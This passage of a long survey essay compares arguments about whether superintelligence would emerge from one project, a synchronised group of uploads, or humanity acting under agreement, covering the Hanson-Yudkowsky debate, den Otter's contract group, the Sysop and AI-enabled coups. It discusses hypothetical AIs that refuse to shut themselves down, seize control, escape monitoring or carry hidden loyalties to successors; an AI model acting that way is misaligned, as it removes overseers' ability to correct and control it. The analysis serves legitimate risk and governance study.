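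Hanson's 2008 post *Fund UberTool?* recast the argument as a business plan. Companies use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes a set of tools forms a circle in which each helps improve the next. An imaginary company, UberTool, claims to have found an especially good set and asks an investor to fund improving it in private until the company can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson thought the investor should be wary because such cycles of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had a large and lasting effect on economic growth.

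One of the three was farming. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* estimates that the population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million over roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, doubling every quarter of a million years. Farming communities then grew far faster. But these figures describe whole populations, so we can't use them to work out how many people it takes to start such a change. According to the same article, only a few of the 4 million took up farming at first. This minority did gain an advantage, but slowly enough for many of its neighbours to learn to farm too.

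#### What it would take for one project to break away

In *Two draft papers*, a June 2006 message to the Extropians' later mailing list, Hanson set two conditions that would change his mind about rapid, isolated self-improvement. The AI would need a far more effective way of producing knowledge, and it would have to share knowledge internally far more easily than with outsiders. A modest advantage in sharing would not be enough. People already share ideas within their own heads much more easily than with each other, yet most innovation comes from ideas that pass between people, because one person innovates so slowly.

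That comparison may not carry over to AI. A person is only one worker, while a company can run thousands of copies of the same AI and give them all an improvement as soon as the company has tested it. Such a company is somewhere between one person and a small economy. We can't tell from the human example whether its internal advantage might be as enormous as Hanson required.

He also argued from history in a conversation summarised by Open Philanthropy (2016), saying that innovators have usually gained a significant but not decisive advantage, because other people copied them or added to their work. Early humans did gain a decisive advantage over other species. During the Industrial Revolution, however, Europeans needed to trade with the rest of the world, and their innovations spread. Still, European countries conquered much of the world before those innovations had spread very far, so the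 example is better evidence that knowledge spreads than that nobody is harmed before it does. Sandberg later wrote equations for this race between growth and spreading.

Hanson's 2023 essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* puts the chance of one well-known disaster scenario at much less than one percent. The scenario requires an advance that is very sudden, improves abilities broadly, and stays secret inside one project for a long time. Hanson considers each of these features rare, and the combination rarer still. His figure also covers further steps, in which the AI becomes an agent with radically changed goals and its owners fail to notice, so his estimate for a local takeoff alone would have to be higher.

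### Thirty humans and thirty chimpanzees

The philosopher Magnus Vinding goes further and asks how much a single mind can do at all. Sotala (2017), in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, sets out the argument of Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence*. It begins with a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Having that ability, Vinding argues, largely means having tools, and he uses the word for five different things:

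- cognitive tools, such as the brain's processes for language or for recognising faces
- anatomical tools, such as vocal cords
- physical tools, in the everyday sense
- cultural tools, meaning the language, ideas and ways of thinking that people pick up from others
- societal tools, such as the manufacturers, shops and delivery companies that let someone obtain a laptop without being able to make one

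A newborn brings only the first two, and even those need other people to develop properly. To illustrate this, Vinding compares a tribe of thirty humans with thirty chimpanzees and says they "rule the Earth about equally little". Humans do have a greater capacity to accumulate information, especially through language, but Vinding calls this ability almost useless in one individual. It becomes powerful when millions of people use it together over generations. Experiments in which larger groups preserved more complicated techniques lend this some support.

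If that is right, an AI that matched one human would still be far from able to overpower humanity. It would need the abilities of human society as a whole, and the easiest way to get those would be to work with society peacefully. Vinding adds that much of the knowledge that keeps an economy running is tacit, meaning that people have it but have never written it down. For example, workers on an oil rig know how to turn the right knobs and handles, and a newcomer can learn this only by trial and error.

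The chimpanzee comparison can also support the other side, as Yudkowsky used it to do. Vinding's thirty humans start without the knowledge of earlier generations, while a language model starts with much of what people have written. It already has many of the cultural tools, but it still lacks physical ones such as the oil rig.

The answer also depends partly on how superintelligence is defined. Bostrom's standard covers only thinking. Vinding's also requires a mind to be able to get things done, which involves everyone who supplies it with electricity, parts and services. A small team could therefore meet Bostrom's standard without meeting Vinding's.

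Vinding and Hanson make different forecasts from similar premises. Hanson expects AI to make the economy grow explosively. Vinding has since argued that human thinking is only one of many bottlenecks, along with energy and manufacturing, and expects growth to roughly follow existing trends.

### A community of machines

In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) reached a similar view by looking for a level of ability at which a program could keep improving itself without limit. Every program that researchers had built to do this had eventually stopped improving. Hall noted that chimpanzees will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI. The average human may fall just short of the necessary level too, since people have limited memories and short lives, and grow less willing to change.

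Hall thought the scientific community does reach it. Its members have different biases, so when most of them are wrong, somebody may still be right, as Alfred Wegener was about continental drift. Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement would need a whole community of AIs as capable as research scientists, so any takeoff would be slower than people had imagined.

One of Hall's reasons for expecting a long delay has not held up. He predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming became one of the first skilled jobs that language models could do well. The community may also be easier to assemble than he suggested. Once a company has one AI that can do a research scientist's job, it can run as many copies as its computers can handle. But the copies are likely to share the same blind spots, and Hall's argument depends on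 scientists who make different mistakes.

In a later paper, "Engineering Utopia", Hall gave an economic reason for AIs to stay connected to everyone else. While one AI tries to improve all its parts, the rest of the economy is improving the same kinds of parts. As Sotala explains the argument, the AI does better to work on whatever it is best at and buy the rest. Economists would add that this can hold even for an AI that is better than its trading partners at everything, as long as its time is scarce. An AI that can easily copy itself has much less reason to trade.

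#### Rising together and leaving humans behind

Hall himself said that trade with humans might not last. *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, a short wiki entry by prhodes, gives computers as an example of what AIs would buy from people until they could make better ones. Hall described an AI community growing from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months. He warned that humans couldn't oversee such a community in real time, and that a "cultural revolution" might sweep through it within minutes.

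Sotala explains why the machines might stop dealing with people. If a digital mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human hired a human for an hour's work, the wait would feel like six weeks. Another digital mind could finish the same job in what feels like an hour. This applies only to mental work, so the machines might go on ordering manufactured goods from humans for some time.

Sotala doubted that tacit knowledge would protect people for longer. He argued that it is essentially pattern recognition, which machines were quickly getting good at. They already beat people at recognising faces, one of Vinding's own examples. DeepMind's software had improved the power efficiency of Google's data centres by 15 percent, although Google's engineers had already worked hard on it. Where the software lacked information, DeepMind could ask for more sensors. Sotala expected businesses to rebuild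 themselves around AI in this way, until nobody needed to know how people used to do the work.

Some of his examples were too hopeful. He cited Uber's plan to replace human drivers, but Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. On the other hand, he repeated a rule of thumb that a program needs at least 10 million labelled examples to match humans at a task, but language models now pick up many new tasks from a handful of examples or a written instruction. Machines have learned tacit knowledge fastest where it leaves traces in text, pictures or recordings, and more slowly where it consists of manual skill.

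The result would be a collective takeoff, in which no single AI gets far ahead of the others, but AIs as a group come to trade only with one another and have little use for humans. Sotala wrote that, depending on how long this took, it might look no different from the older scenario with one runaway AI. Capability could rise across thousands of projects at once, as Sandberg and Hanson expected, and most people could still have no part in it.

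### The view in 2026

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers in a Google team, make the most confident recent statement of this case in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They call the idea of a single mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They expect the next intelligence explosion to be plural and social, with billions of humans working alongside hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

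Their historical argument resembles Vinding's. They say earlier jumps in intelligence came from new ways of thinking together rather than from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let people build on knowledge they could not have worked out alone. Writing, law and bureaucracy then produced institutions that held more knowledge than any one member. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, but the system worked anyway. They see language models, which are trained on the written record of all this, as the next step in the sequence.

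They also offer evidence from inside reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. In an earlier study, Evans and other researchers found that two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce something like a debate as they reason, with different perspectives that question and check one another. When the researchers strengthened this conversational style, accuracy on hard problems changed with it, which suggests that the debate helps to cause the better answers. The behavior grew when developers rewarded the models only for reasoning correctly, without training them to debate.

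This is evidence about how good reasoning works, but it doesn't show that superintelligence needs a whole society, because the debate takes place inside one model, which one company can own and run. Evans and colleagues also describe agents that split into copies, share out a problem and recombine their results. If a society of thought fits in a data centre, a fairly small team could have one to itself. Evans and colleagues base their case for a plural future more on the historical pattern, and on their expectation that people and AIs will keep working in mixed groups. They want designers to build institutions for those groups, with AIs in different branches of government and business checking each other.

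### How the 2008 predictions have fared

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about many smaller questions that would be settled before any superintelligence arrived. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 forum post, went through the book of their debate and scored the two men on each question by whose readers would have been more surprised by what happened. Its author concluded that Hanson had done a little better, but accepted that a different weighting could give anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson. The table adds how the same questions look in late 2026.

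| Question | Closer in the 2023 scoring | Closer in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is a vast hand-written store of facts a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before uploading? | Yudkowsky, who said yes, by a little | Yudkowsky, more clearly |
| Can AIs easily exchange what they have learned? | Hanson, who said yes | Hanson, with reservations |
| Do improvements to one AI project help others? | Hanson, who said yes | Hanson |
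| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it | Hanson, less clearly |
| Can the right design do without human knowledge? | Neither | Neither |
| Will a few large insights be enough? | Hanson, who expected many small ones, on one reading | Hanson, on the same reading |

Hanson's clearest mistake was about Cyc, a project that tries to build AI by writing down facts about the world in logical form, about 25 million so far. He praised its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration". Yudkowsky replied that anyone could expose the problem by replacing the English words with random symbols and checking what knowledge remained. The mistake matters here because Cyc was an attempt to build intelligence from many small pieces, and general learning methods did far better. Yudkowsky's picture would suggest that result, though these methods needed an enormous amount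 of human writing to learn from.

Commenters disagreed most about whether AIs can exchange what they have learned. The post sided with Hanson, who thought they can, because developers routinely reuse parts of one neural network in another and can even combine two related image generators by averaging their numerical weights. One commenter thought this was plainly wrong. He wrote that two language models could not pass knowledge to each other directly, and that the best anyone could do was train one on the other's output. Developers now routinely do this, which they call distillation, and they also merge language models that started from the same base. Models with separate origins still can't use each other's concepts directly. But the dispute was over whether ability stays within one project, and it does not if a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers.

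On computing power, Yudkowsky had extended his guess about desktop computers even to a machine from 1996. The post traces the rise of deep learning to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that succeeded largely because its makers ran it on graphics chips, which let them make it much bigger. For years afterwards, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months. A commenter objected that better methods were also letting small models match older ones ten times their size.

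Events since then have made the two harder to separate. Tillman (2026) writes that letting models use more computing power while they answer has probably sped up AI progress. Developers first had to find a training method that made long reasoning useful, and the method then improved results by using more computing power. The method also spread quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 and explained how it had trained the model.

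Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about how much an AI would need accumulated human knowledge. Hanson said that everyone else would still outcompete a group of people who had better brains but were isolated in a forest. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side. Hanson called it very small evidence, since he had always allowed that a narrow tool could manage without human knowledge. DeepMind's later system for the more complicated game *StarCraft II* did start from human games, and GPT-4 learned from a large fraction of everything people have written.

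One commenter thought Hanson was right on this question, arguing that the most useful systems mostly imitated experts and produced little new knowledge. That was fair in 2023, but AI systems have since proved mathematical results that no human had proved. They learned first from human writing, then improved by practicing on problems whose answers a computer could check. Human knowledge seems to have been necessary at the start, as Hanson thought, but not to have set the limit he might have expected.

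The same commenter judged Yudkowsky clearly ahead on how soon AI would arrive and how general its designs would be, and Hanson clearly ahead on the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell to the whole world. Hanson's successes are stronger evidence against a small team in a basement than for a rise across all of society, because the cost that shuts out a small team also shuts out almost everyone else. A few very large companies now lead the research, so the initiating team is likely to be far bigger than Yudkowsky's and far smaller than Sandberg's.

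## The case for a closed group that makes the transition at the same moment

If a few people could reach superintelligence far ahead of everyone else, as defenders of the spike believe, then almost everyone alive would be in danger from whoever got there first. Den Otter treated this as a problem of personal survival. He proposed a contract group, whose members would develop uploading together and then all upload at the same moment. He worked out the details mostly while arguing with Yudkowsky.

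### Why nobody should go first

In March 1999 den Otter wrote that any Power "which isn't you" is an unacceptable threat. "Power" was the list's word for a superintelligent being, whether it began as a person or a program. He argued that humans could not predict what such a being would do and would be completely at its mercy, so a rational person would do almost anything to delay the transition until he could take part himself.

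That July, den Otter argued that people are kind and cooperate because they are weak and need each other. A nearly all-powerful mind would need nobody, could edit out any affection left over from its human past, and would see other people as a source of future competitors. He concluded that a candidate's good character was no protection, because even the most benevolent person might turn murderous after the upload.

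The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross found this framework disturbing and asked, "Where's this paranoia coming from?" He argued that if the roboticist Hans Moravec was right about how much computing power a human mind requires, there would be plenty for everyone at first. Turning the solar system into computers would take many years, so Stross saw no early reason for uploads to harm people who had not uploaded. Den Otter later wrote that minds could still come into conflict over security, even if resources never ran short. Both men were guessing at the motives of such minds. But den Otter's plan could still be justified if a hostile first upload were unlikely, provided the risk was large enough to be worth a great deal of trouble to avoid.

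Den Otter also thought that ordinary people would never get to upload. He expected expensive prototypes to appear in one or a few laboratories and the transition to follow almost immediately, before prices could fall. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) had described nearly the opposite, a world soon dominated by uploads because they can copy themselves quickly and cheaply. Both could be right, since the first scan might be very expensive while copying the finished upload costs almost nothing. That would be a problem for a contract group, because a member who made ten thousand copies of himself would have a large advantage over the others without being any smarter.

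### From fundraising to upload

Den Otter first called the group a "Singularity Club". It would follow the relevant technologies, get rich by any effective means and set up its own research facility. When Yudkowsky pointed out that the list's members had no money and no power, den Otter agreed that this was a major flaw. "Money=power, money=life," he wrote. He didn't think members needed to like each other to cooperate, since joining would improve each one's chance of survival.

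In principle anyone could join. Den Otter said he did not care whether the group had 6, 600 or 6,000 members, as long as they uploaded simultaneously. He did not expect many people to join, because he had told hundreds what was coming and almost none had listened.

The group would test uploading on rodents, dogs and monkeys before trying it on people. For the first human tests, den Otter wanted volunteers who did not grasp the full potential of being uploaded. He suggested serious computer gamers, who he thought would line up to enter the "ultimate game". He also hoped to make the procedure reversible by leaving the brain intact.

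Yudkowsky objected that animal tests would cover only the scanning, not the later increase from human to superhuman intelligence. Den Otter answered that each upload could run copies of himself at very slow speed, test changes on them, and adopt the changes that worked. The upload would then delete the copies or merge with them, and Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind.

Den Otter and Yudkowsky agreed that nobody could force a sufficiently advanced mind to do anything, so den Otter wanted a "dumb" computer, one too simple to have plans of its own, to run the upload sequence.

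Den Otter left open what should happen next. He imagined putting each upload in a self-sufficient capsule and shooting it into space, so that the members would have to fight any later war in the physical world. Alternatively, they could share a single medium and fight or merge in virtual reality. He thought a hive mind might prove a necessary compromise, though it would not appeal to individualists like himself.

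He also did not promise that the members would stay equal. Non-sentient AIs might keep them equal for a while, but "sooner or later it's every upload for himself". The simultaneous start was supposed to give everyone a fair chance, and he did not predict who would survive.

Den Otter's forecasts for people outside the group varied. In July 1999 he argued that if the uploads kept their personalities, the altruists among them would protect ordinary humans, and the rest would not risk a deadly conflict over it. He put the chance of survival at better than 10% for everyone and up to 50% for members. But when Yudkowsky described the plan in March 2000 as uploading and then erasing the rest of humanity, den Otter replied, "This is optional," and added that every ascending mind would do it if that was the most logical course. This would give outsiders little reassurance, and the group would need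 their technology.

### Lorrey's proposal to screen candidates

Another list member, Mike Lorrey, argued that somebody has to upload first, because nobody ever will if nobody may go before anybody else. A few people would test the technology, then those who could afford it would use it, and their effect on the economy would help others to follow. Lorrey preferred to choose the first people carefully. He would question them about their integrity using lie detectors and voice-stress analysis, and have them take something like an oath of office, since he regarded the position of "god" as an office.

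Den Otter replied that this screening would catch people who lie badly or are openly unstable, but miss the really dangerous ones. Candidates could bribe the investigators, and the rich and powerful had no reason to submit to an interview. He also doubted that an honest person's values would survive the upload.

That last reply also counts against his own plan, because the members would sign their contract as humans but have to keep it as very different beings. Lorrey's point about going first still applies, since the test volunteers in den Otter's plan would upload before the members. Den Otter relied on the volunteers not understanding what they had been given, but a gamer whose mind could be upgraded might soon work it out.

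Yudkowsky joined the discussion the same day. He said he wouldn't trust any mind, including his own, unless he could see its source code. He thought a large organisation would probably develop uploading first, and would choose somebody known for respecting other people's goals. He predicted that if den Otter ever became rich enough to develop uploading without such an organisation, "someone would get scared and nuke his laboratories".

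### Whether the winner would still be the same person

Yudkowsky also argued that nobody had a selfish reason to race. He put the chance that some humans would transcend with their selves preserved, while the others died, at "effectively zero". He reasoned that people whose selves survived uploading would not kill their fellow humans, and that anyone changed enough to do so would be dead as well, and something else would have won.

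Den Otter answered that he had changed almost completely since he was two years old and still considered himself the same person. He was willing to change again as long as he stayed conscious and reasonably in control. His argument is stronger than Yudkowsky's, because people can commit mass murder without becoming somebody else. Yudkowsky's argument also wouldn't help the losers, who would be dead whether or not the winner had kept his identity.

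In the same post Yudkowsky said den Otter's premises implied that if only one human can become a Power, everyone will sabotage everyone else's project and the world will become a "snake-pit". Den Otter's group was meant to avoid this. In November 1999 den Otter wrote that the aim was to stop anyone from getting a head start, and that "synchronized ascension of the project team" was the obvious solution because nobody was likely to become a Power alone. This would give members a reason to stop sabotaging one another, but the group would be a larger target for outsiders.

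### The Sysop

Yudkowsky thought the plan would fail long before loyalty became a concern. In July 1999 he estimated that nanotechnology would become possible in 2015, superhuman AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040, reaching the average person in 2060. He based the 2040 date on work by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. He took that date to mean a single upload, made with an effort like the Manhattan Project and a scan that destroyed the brain.

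Den Otter accepted the order of these dates. Because he wanted to be in the first wave of uploads, he thought he would have to hold back AI for twenty years rather than forty, which he called very hard but feasible. Yudkowsky replied that someone who waits until everyone can upload at once will always fall behind a researcher who accepts no such conditions.

In March 2000 Yudkowsky proposed an alternative, the "Sysop", named after the system operator who runs a computer network. *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* describes it as a superintelligent AI that would let everyone, including den Otter, upload and upgrade, while preventing them from harming each other. It would have to stay more intelligent than any of them. They would probably reach the physical world only through its interface, much as a program works through an operating system. He doubted that this would feel restrictive to anyone who didn't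 want to hurt people.

Den Otter's group planned to become superintelligent rather than build a superintelligence, but Yudkowsky argued that it would end up building one anyway. He imagined a thousand uploads living on separate hardware in space. They would be safe if defence always beat attack, but if attack won, they would fight until one remained. Having the whole solar system would not be a thousand times as much fun as having a thousandth of it, so each member should prefer a guaranteed share. They would therefore need a peace treaty. Since they would trust no human judge, Yudkowsky expected them to create a superintelligence, which he called a Sysop, to enforce it.

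Den Otter half agreed, "for the time being", and said the main issue was now how intelligent the Sysop should be. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a dumb one, because an AI clever enough to be useful in that role would see for itself that it needed to become cleverer.

#### "Who monitors the Sysop?"

Den Otter asked this because a guardian that nobody can stop might develop a fault, or decide it had better things to do. He asked the list to imagine a government that implanted a chip in everyone to correct harmful behaviour. Most members would be furious, and he didn't see why the same arrangement would be acceptable from a more intelligent guardian.

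Yudkowsky replied that people distrust governments because humans evolved to be corruptible, but an AI would not have evolved that way. He had considered giving the programmers an override, but thought the anxiety it would cause everyone else outweighed the danger of leaving it out. "We'll just have to get it right the first time," he wrote. He argued that if the Sysop did not turn on people within a few hours, people would be safe forever. Den Otter pointed out that such a mind might experience a few hours as millions of years.

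Den Otter then suggested building three to ten independent Sysops and carrying out only the commands that most of them supported, as with the computers on the Space Shuttle. Yudkowsky saw no advantage in a group of minds over a single mind. He later added that giving several individuals the same design was likely to cause trouble, and that it was better to build the redundancy into one individual.

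Yudkowsky never really answered the question. An AI without human vices may still have a programming error, and he had just ruled out the means of correcting one. He has since abandoned this kind of optimism. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post, describes a talk in about 2001 where he presented the Sysop to an audience of five, and contrasts it with his later campaign for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

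#### Levelling everyone and then leaving

Den Otter proposed a compromise in which synthetic minds would make sure everyone uploaded and reached roughly the same level, by speeding some people up and slowing others down. The synthetic minds would then shut themselves down or merge with the human ones, so no permanent guardian would remain in charge. This would extend the simultaneous transition from a closed group to all of humanity.

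Yudkowsky had considered something similar, an AI that would upload humanity, pause its own development for what felt to the uploads like a couple of million years, and then continue. He doubted that the AI would stop, because it would be unsure that pausing was right and would reason that a little more intelligence would settle the matter. Den Otter admitted that the AIs might change and seize control before the shutdown. His compromise therefore kept the danger he most objected to, but for a shorter time.

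In March 2000 Yudkowsky said that his own proposal, a self-improving AI with Sysop instructions, was "a realistic possibility" before 2015, and that the simultaneous upload of a thousand people was not. Neither has happened. He was right about the upload, but that was a much easier prediction.

### Thirty percent against a tenth of one percent

On 14 March 2000 Yudkowsky estimated that a Sysop had at least a 30% chance of working. He gave each person in a group that uploaded without one at most a 0.1% chance of surviving, even if the technology existed. He argued that anyone who wanted to survive should therefore prefer the Sysop, whatever they felt about freedom.

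Den Otter asked where the numbers came from. Yudkowsky said he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air", though he later defended a range of 10% to 70%. The 0.1% assumes that a thousand members upload, only one can survive, and each has an equal chance.

So the smaller number assumes a group of a thousand and a single survivor. With six members, the same reasoning gives each member about a 17% chance, which falls inside Yudkowsky's range for the Sysop. Den Otter said the group would probably be much smaller than a thousand. Yudkowsky replied that a smaller group was less likely to obtain the technology at all.

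Den Otter also rejected the single survivor. He expected the uploads to agree to a truce based on mutual assured destruction, in which nobody attacks because the victims would destroy the attacker. He argued that if this had worked for "tribes of highly irrational monkeys", it ought to work for rational superintelligences. He thought the truce raised the uploads' chances to about the Sysop's level. If it came to a war, he wrote, he would "rather fight a thousand peers than one massively superior Power".

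Yudkowsky eventually gave such a truce a 20% to 40% chance of being stable once the uploads had all become Powers, but he doubted they could reach that point together. "I really don't think you can get there from here," he wrote. He called upgrading an "inherently runaway process, and therefore inherently unsynchronized". In his view, the first person able to rewrite his own source code would win, or would build a Sysop before somebody else did. The group would have to prevent this at every stage, without a single failure.

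### How much one cheat would matter

Neither man calculated how quickly the risk of betrayal grows with the size of the group. If, for example, each member independently has a 1% chance of trying to go early, the chance that nobody tries is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of members. The last column of the table is for groups whose members also watch each other well enough to stop 99 of every 100 attempts.

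| Members | Chance that nobody tries | Chance that nobody succeeds, with inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | About 0.004% | 90% |
| 6,000 | Practically zero | 55% |

The 1% figure is invented, and members of a real group would not decide independently. Someone who suspects that another member is about to cheat has a reason to cheat first, so a group whose members distrust each other could do far worse than the table shows. *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, a 2009 post to the Extropians' later mailing list, points out that copies of one person can trust each other as much as they trust themselves, so a group of copies would face less of this risk. But such a group would be no use to den Otter unless he was the person copied.

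How closely the members have to synchronise depends on how fast they expect to improve. If capability doubles every day, a member who cheats by starting a week early is seven doublings ahead, a factor of 128, while one who starts an hour early is only about 3% ahead. If capability doubles once a year, even a week's head start gives a lead of little more than 1%.

Starting together is not enough to keep the members equal, either. If one member doubles in capability every 22 hours and the others every 24, after four weeks it will be nearly six times as capable as each of them, even without cheating. Yudkowsky raised this problem in November 1999, when he asked den Otter how he planned to keep the upgrades in perfect synchronisation.

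### Contracts, inspection and smaller steps

An ordinary contract could help most before the upload, because a court could punish a member who broke it but could do little about a superintelligence. The contract could settle who owned the equipment and require several members to approve each use of it. Yudkowsky thought uploads would keep an agreement only if the others could retaliate against any that cheated. He dismissed the idea that they would all cooperate because each knew the others reasoned in the same way.

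Members might inspect each other's minds instead. Yudkowsky described a three-person scheme in which two people took turns upgrading suspended versions of themselves while the third, unmodified, supervised. He admitted that any of the three would probably have a chance to seize power. He also offered to start den Otter's whole group at the same time and walk away, to judge their upgrades, or to write an AI that would do the job. Den Otter liked the idea of a specialised uploading AI, but replied that Yudkowsky was clever enough to hide almost anything in its source code, so the group would still have to rely on trust.

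A human mind would be even harder to check. Yudkowsky told another list member that he almost certainly wouldn't trust that person's source code even if he could see it. The group could more easily watch the hardware, by counting the processors that each upload used and measuring how fast they ran. This would expose a member who secretly made copies or sped up, but it might miss one who had found a better way to think.

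Smaller steps would reduce what a cheat could gain. If each member must wait after every doubling until the others have caught up, a member who breaks the rule and gets one step ahead is twice as capable as each of the others, rather than 128 times as capable. The others together could probably still stop him. Den Otter had a similar idea in December 1999. He suggested that people might gradually add hardware to their bodies and brains until the biological parts became redundant, and thought this would avoid many of the risks of a synchronised upload.

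The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to making the transition in small steps. Yudkowsky attributed the balance between the nuclear powers to the slow growth of their arsenals, which let each side answer an attack at any point with roughly equal force. Other countries would need a long time to build a full arsenal, and everyone would see it coming. He expected nanotechnology to remove these safeguards, because one person in a laboratory could go from nothing to a complete arsenal within hours. Small steps would work only if no member could take several before the others noticed.

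They would also take longer, and rivals outside the group would have no reason to wait. To be safe, den Otter's group would have to finish before every other project while still taking the time to check its own members, or persuade the other projects to accept the same limits.

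## The case for a transition made by all of humanity under agreement

A contract group that has to persuade every rival project to accept its limits is already negotiating something close to a world treaty. Some people would start with such a treaty and make everyone's consent a condition of any transition.

People who want all of humanity to make the transition under agreement have different reasons, and the reasons don't all support the same agreement. People who fear a revolt by those left behind may be content if everyone can see what the leaders are doing. A fair division of the gains is a separate demand, and so is a veto over anyone who might use the technology to take power.

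### The people left behind

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, gave a version of the prudential argument in 1998, in a comment for Hanson's symposium on Vinge. He expected most of humanity to take no part in a singularity. The few who did would still need supplies and physical safety, and would have to protect them against "the slings and arrows of outraged humanity". He also thought most people would barely notice the departure, which is hard to reconcile with their being outraged by it. Benford did not call for an agreement, but if he was right about supplies, a small group has a selfish reason to seek the consent of the people who provide them.

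Sandberg had worked through the problem in February of that year, after den Otter warned that "the powers that be will crush us like worms" unless transhumanists organised. Sandberg expected the differences between people to grow as progress sped up, even if the leaders shared much of what they learned. He thought the outcome would depend on whether the have-nots could hurt the haves.

If the have-nots couldn't strike back, he expected resentment but little violence, since leaders who no longer gained anything from other people would find it easier to break off contact than to get rid of them. If the have-nots could strike back, for example through terrorism, the leaders would have no easy options. Goodwill would make an attack less likely but wouldn't rule it out. The leaders could try to disarm everyone else, by policing them or even by "subtle brainwashing", but they would lose useful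 help and alarm whoever was just behind them. Or they could advance until nobody could harm them, if they could tell beforehand how far ahead they needed to be.

Sandberg was more hopeful about a world without large gaps between players, in which the rest could ally against even the strongest. A player that secretly planned a jump ahead could upset this balance by becoming dominant before anybody could react. He therefore thought nearly everyone would gain from mutual openness, with the leading players demanding it of each other. Openness would also let the weaker players show that they were not planning an attack.

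This is a good argument for inspection, but it only partly supports a universal agreement. Sandberg thought racing ahead to safety was the only one of the leaders' options that looked completely stable. A team that expected to finish within days, as Clemmensen did, could take the same analysis as a reason to hurry and keep quiet.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a possible future in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The threat works only while countries can detect and reach those projects. They probably can when a training run needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they are much less likely to be able to when the project is a few people in a basement.

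### Sharing the gains and the decision

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Everyone on Earth bears the risk of a failed transition, so everyone should share the benefits if it succeeds. He suggested that a company could start by promising to share any profits above some enormous level, such as a trillion dollars a year, because the expected cost of that promise is very low while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first.

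One company could honour this principle while doing all the work alone, as long as it shared the proceeds. Requiring consent is stricter. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely (cited in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

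People whose lives are at risk have a reasonable claim to be asked, whatever share of the profits they get. It is much less clear how humanity could answer. A vote among governments would leave out people whose governments don't represent them, and requiring unanimity would let any one country stop everyone else.

### A few people with a loyal workforce

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the fear of concentrated power. Seizing a country has so far required the help of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that can do their jobs would remove this check.

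A leader might replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Developers might give a system a hidden loyalty, which it could pass on to successors it helped build. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and develop weapons far better than its opponents could. In each case, the people taking power could remain at human-level intelligence.

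The paper recommends rules against such loyalties, audits to find hidden ones, and access to the best systems for more than one group. A single country with working courts could do all this without a world agreement. The case for an international agreement is stronger when the danger is that one country will dominate the others, or that its own government is planning the coup. Scher and colleagues think perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence on the present course.

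### Communion and common knowledge

Some people see making the transition together as part of its purpose. Cannon (2026) argues for this as a Mormon transhumanist in *The Urgency of Superintelligent Communion*. His tradition teaches that people can become like God, a process called theosis, and he thinks most of his fellow believers wrongly imagine it as a personal reward. He argues that communities become like God, and that enhancing individuals without this shared purpose is "a more sophisticated form of selfishness". At superintelligent scale, he says, such selfishness would be the ultimate extinction risk.

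Cannon calls religion the most powerful social technology and wants to use it to direct the integration of human and machine intelligence. A shared purpose could make an agreement easier to keep. But the essay includes no procedure by which people of different religions, or none, might settle on a shared purpose, and they would have to do that before reaching a universal agreement.

The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research offers a civic version of this case. In a November 2025 talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. He uses the word much more loosely than Bostrom does.

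Weyl's practical argument, which doesn't depend on the definition, is that AI systems cut off from people are dangerous because they lack the feedback that would keep them in balance. One of his examples was Kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing that gave factory workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process so they could improve their own part of it. He also praised Polis, a tool the Taiwanese government has used to show people where opposing groups agree. Such a tool might help a large population find terms it could accept, though a decision about superintelligence would be a far harder test.

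### Building it together

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) is one of the most detailed plans for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. AGI here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought describes most of this work as less finished than its usual publications, and does not plan to continue it.

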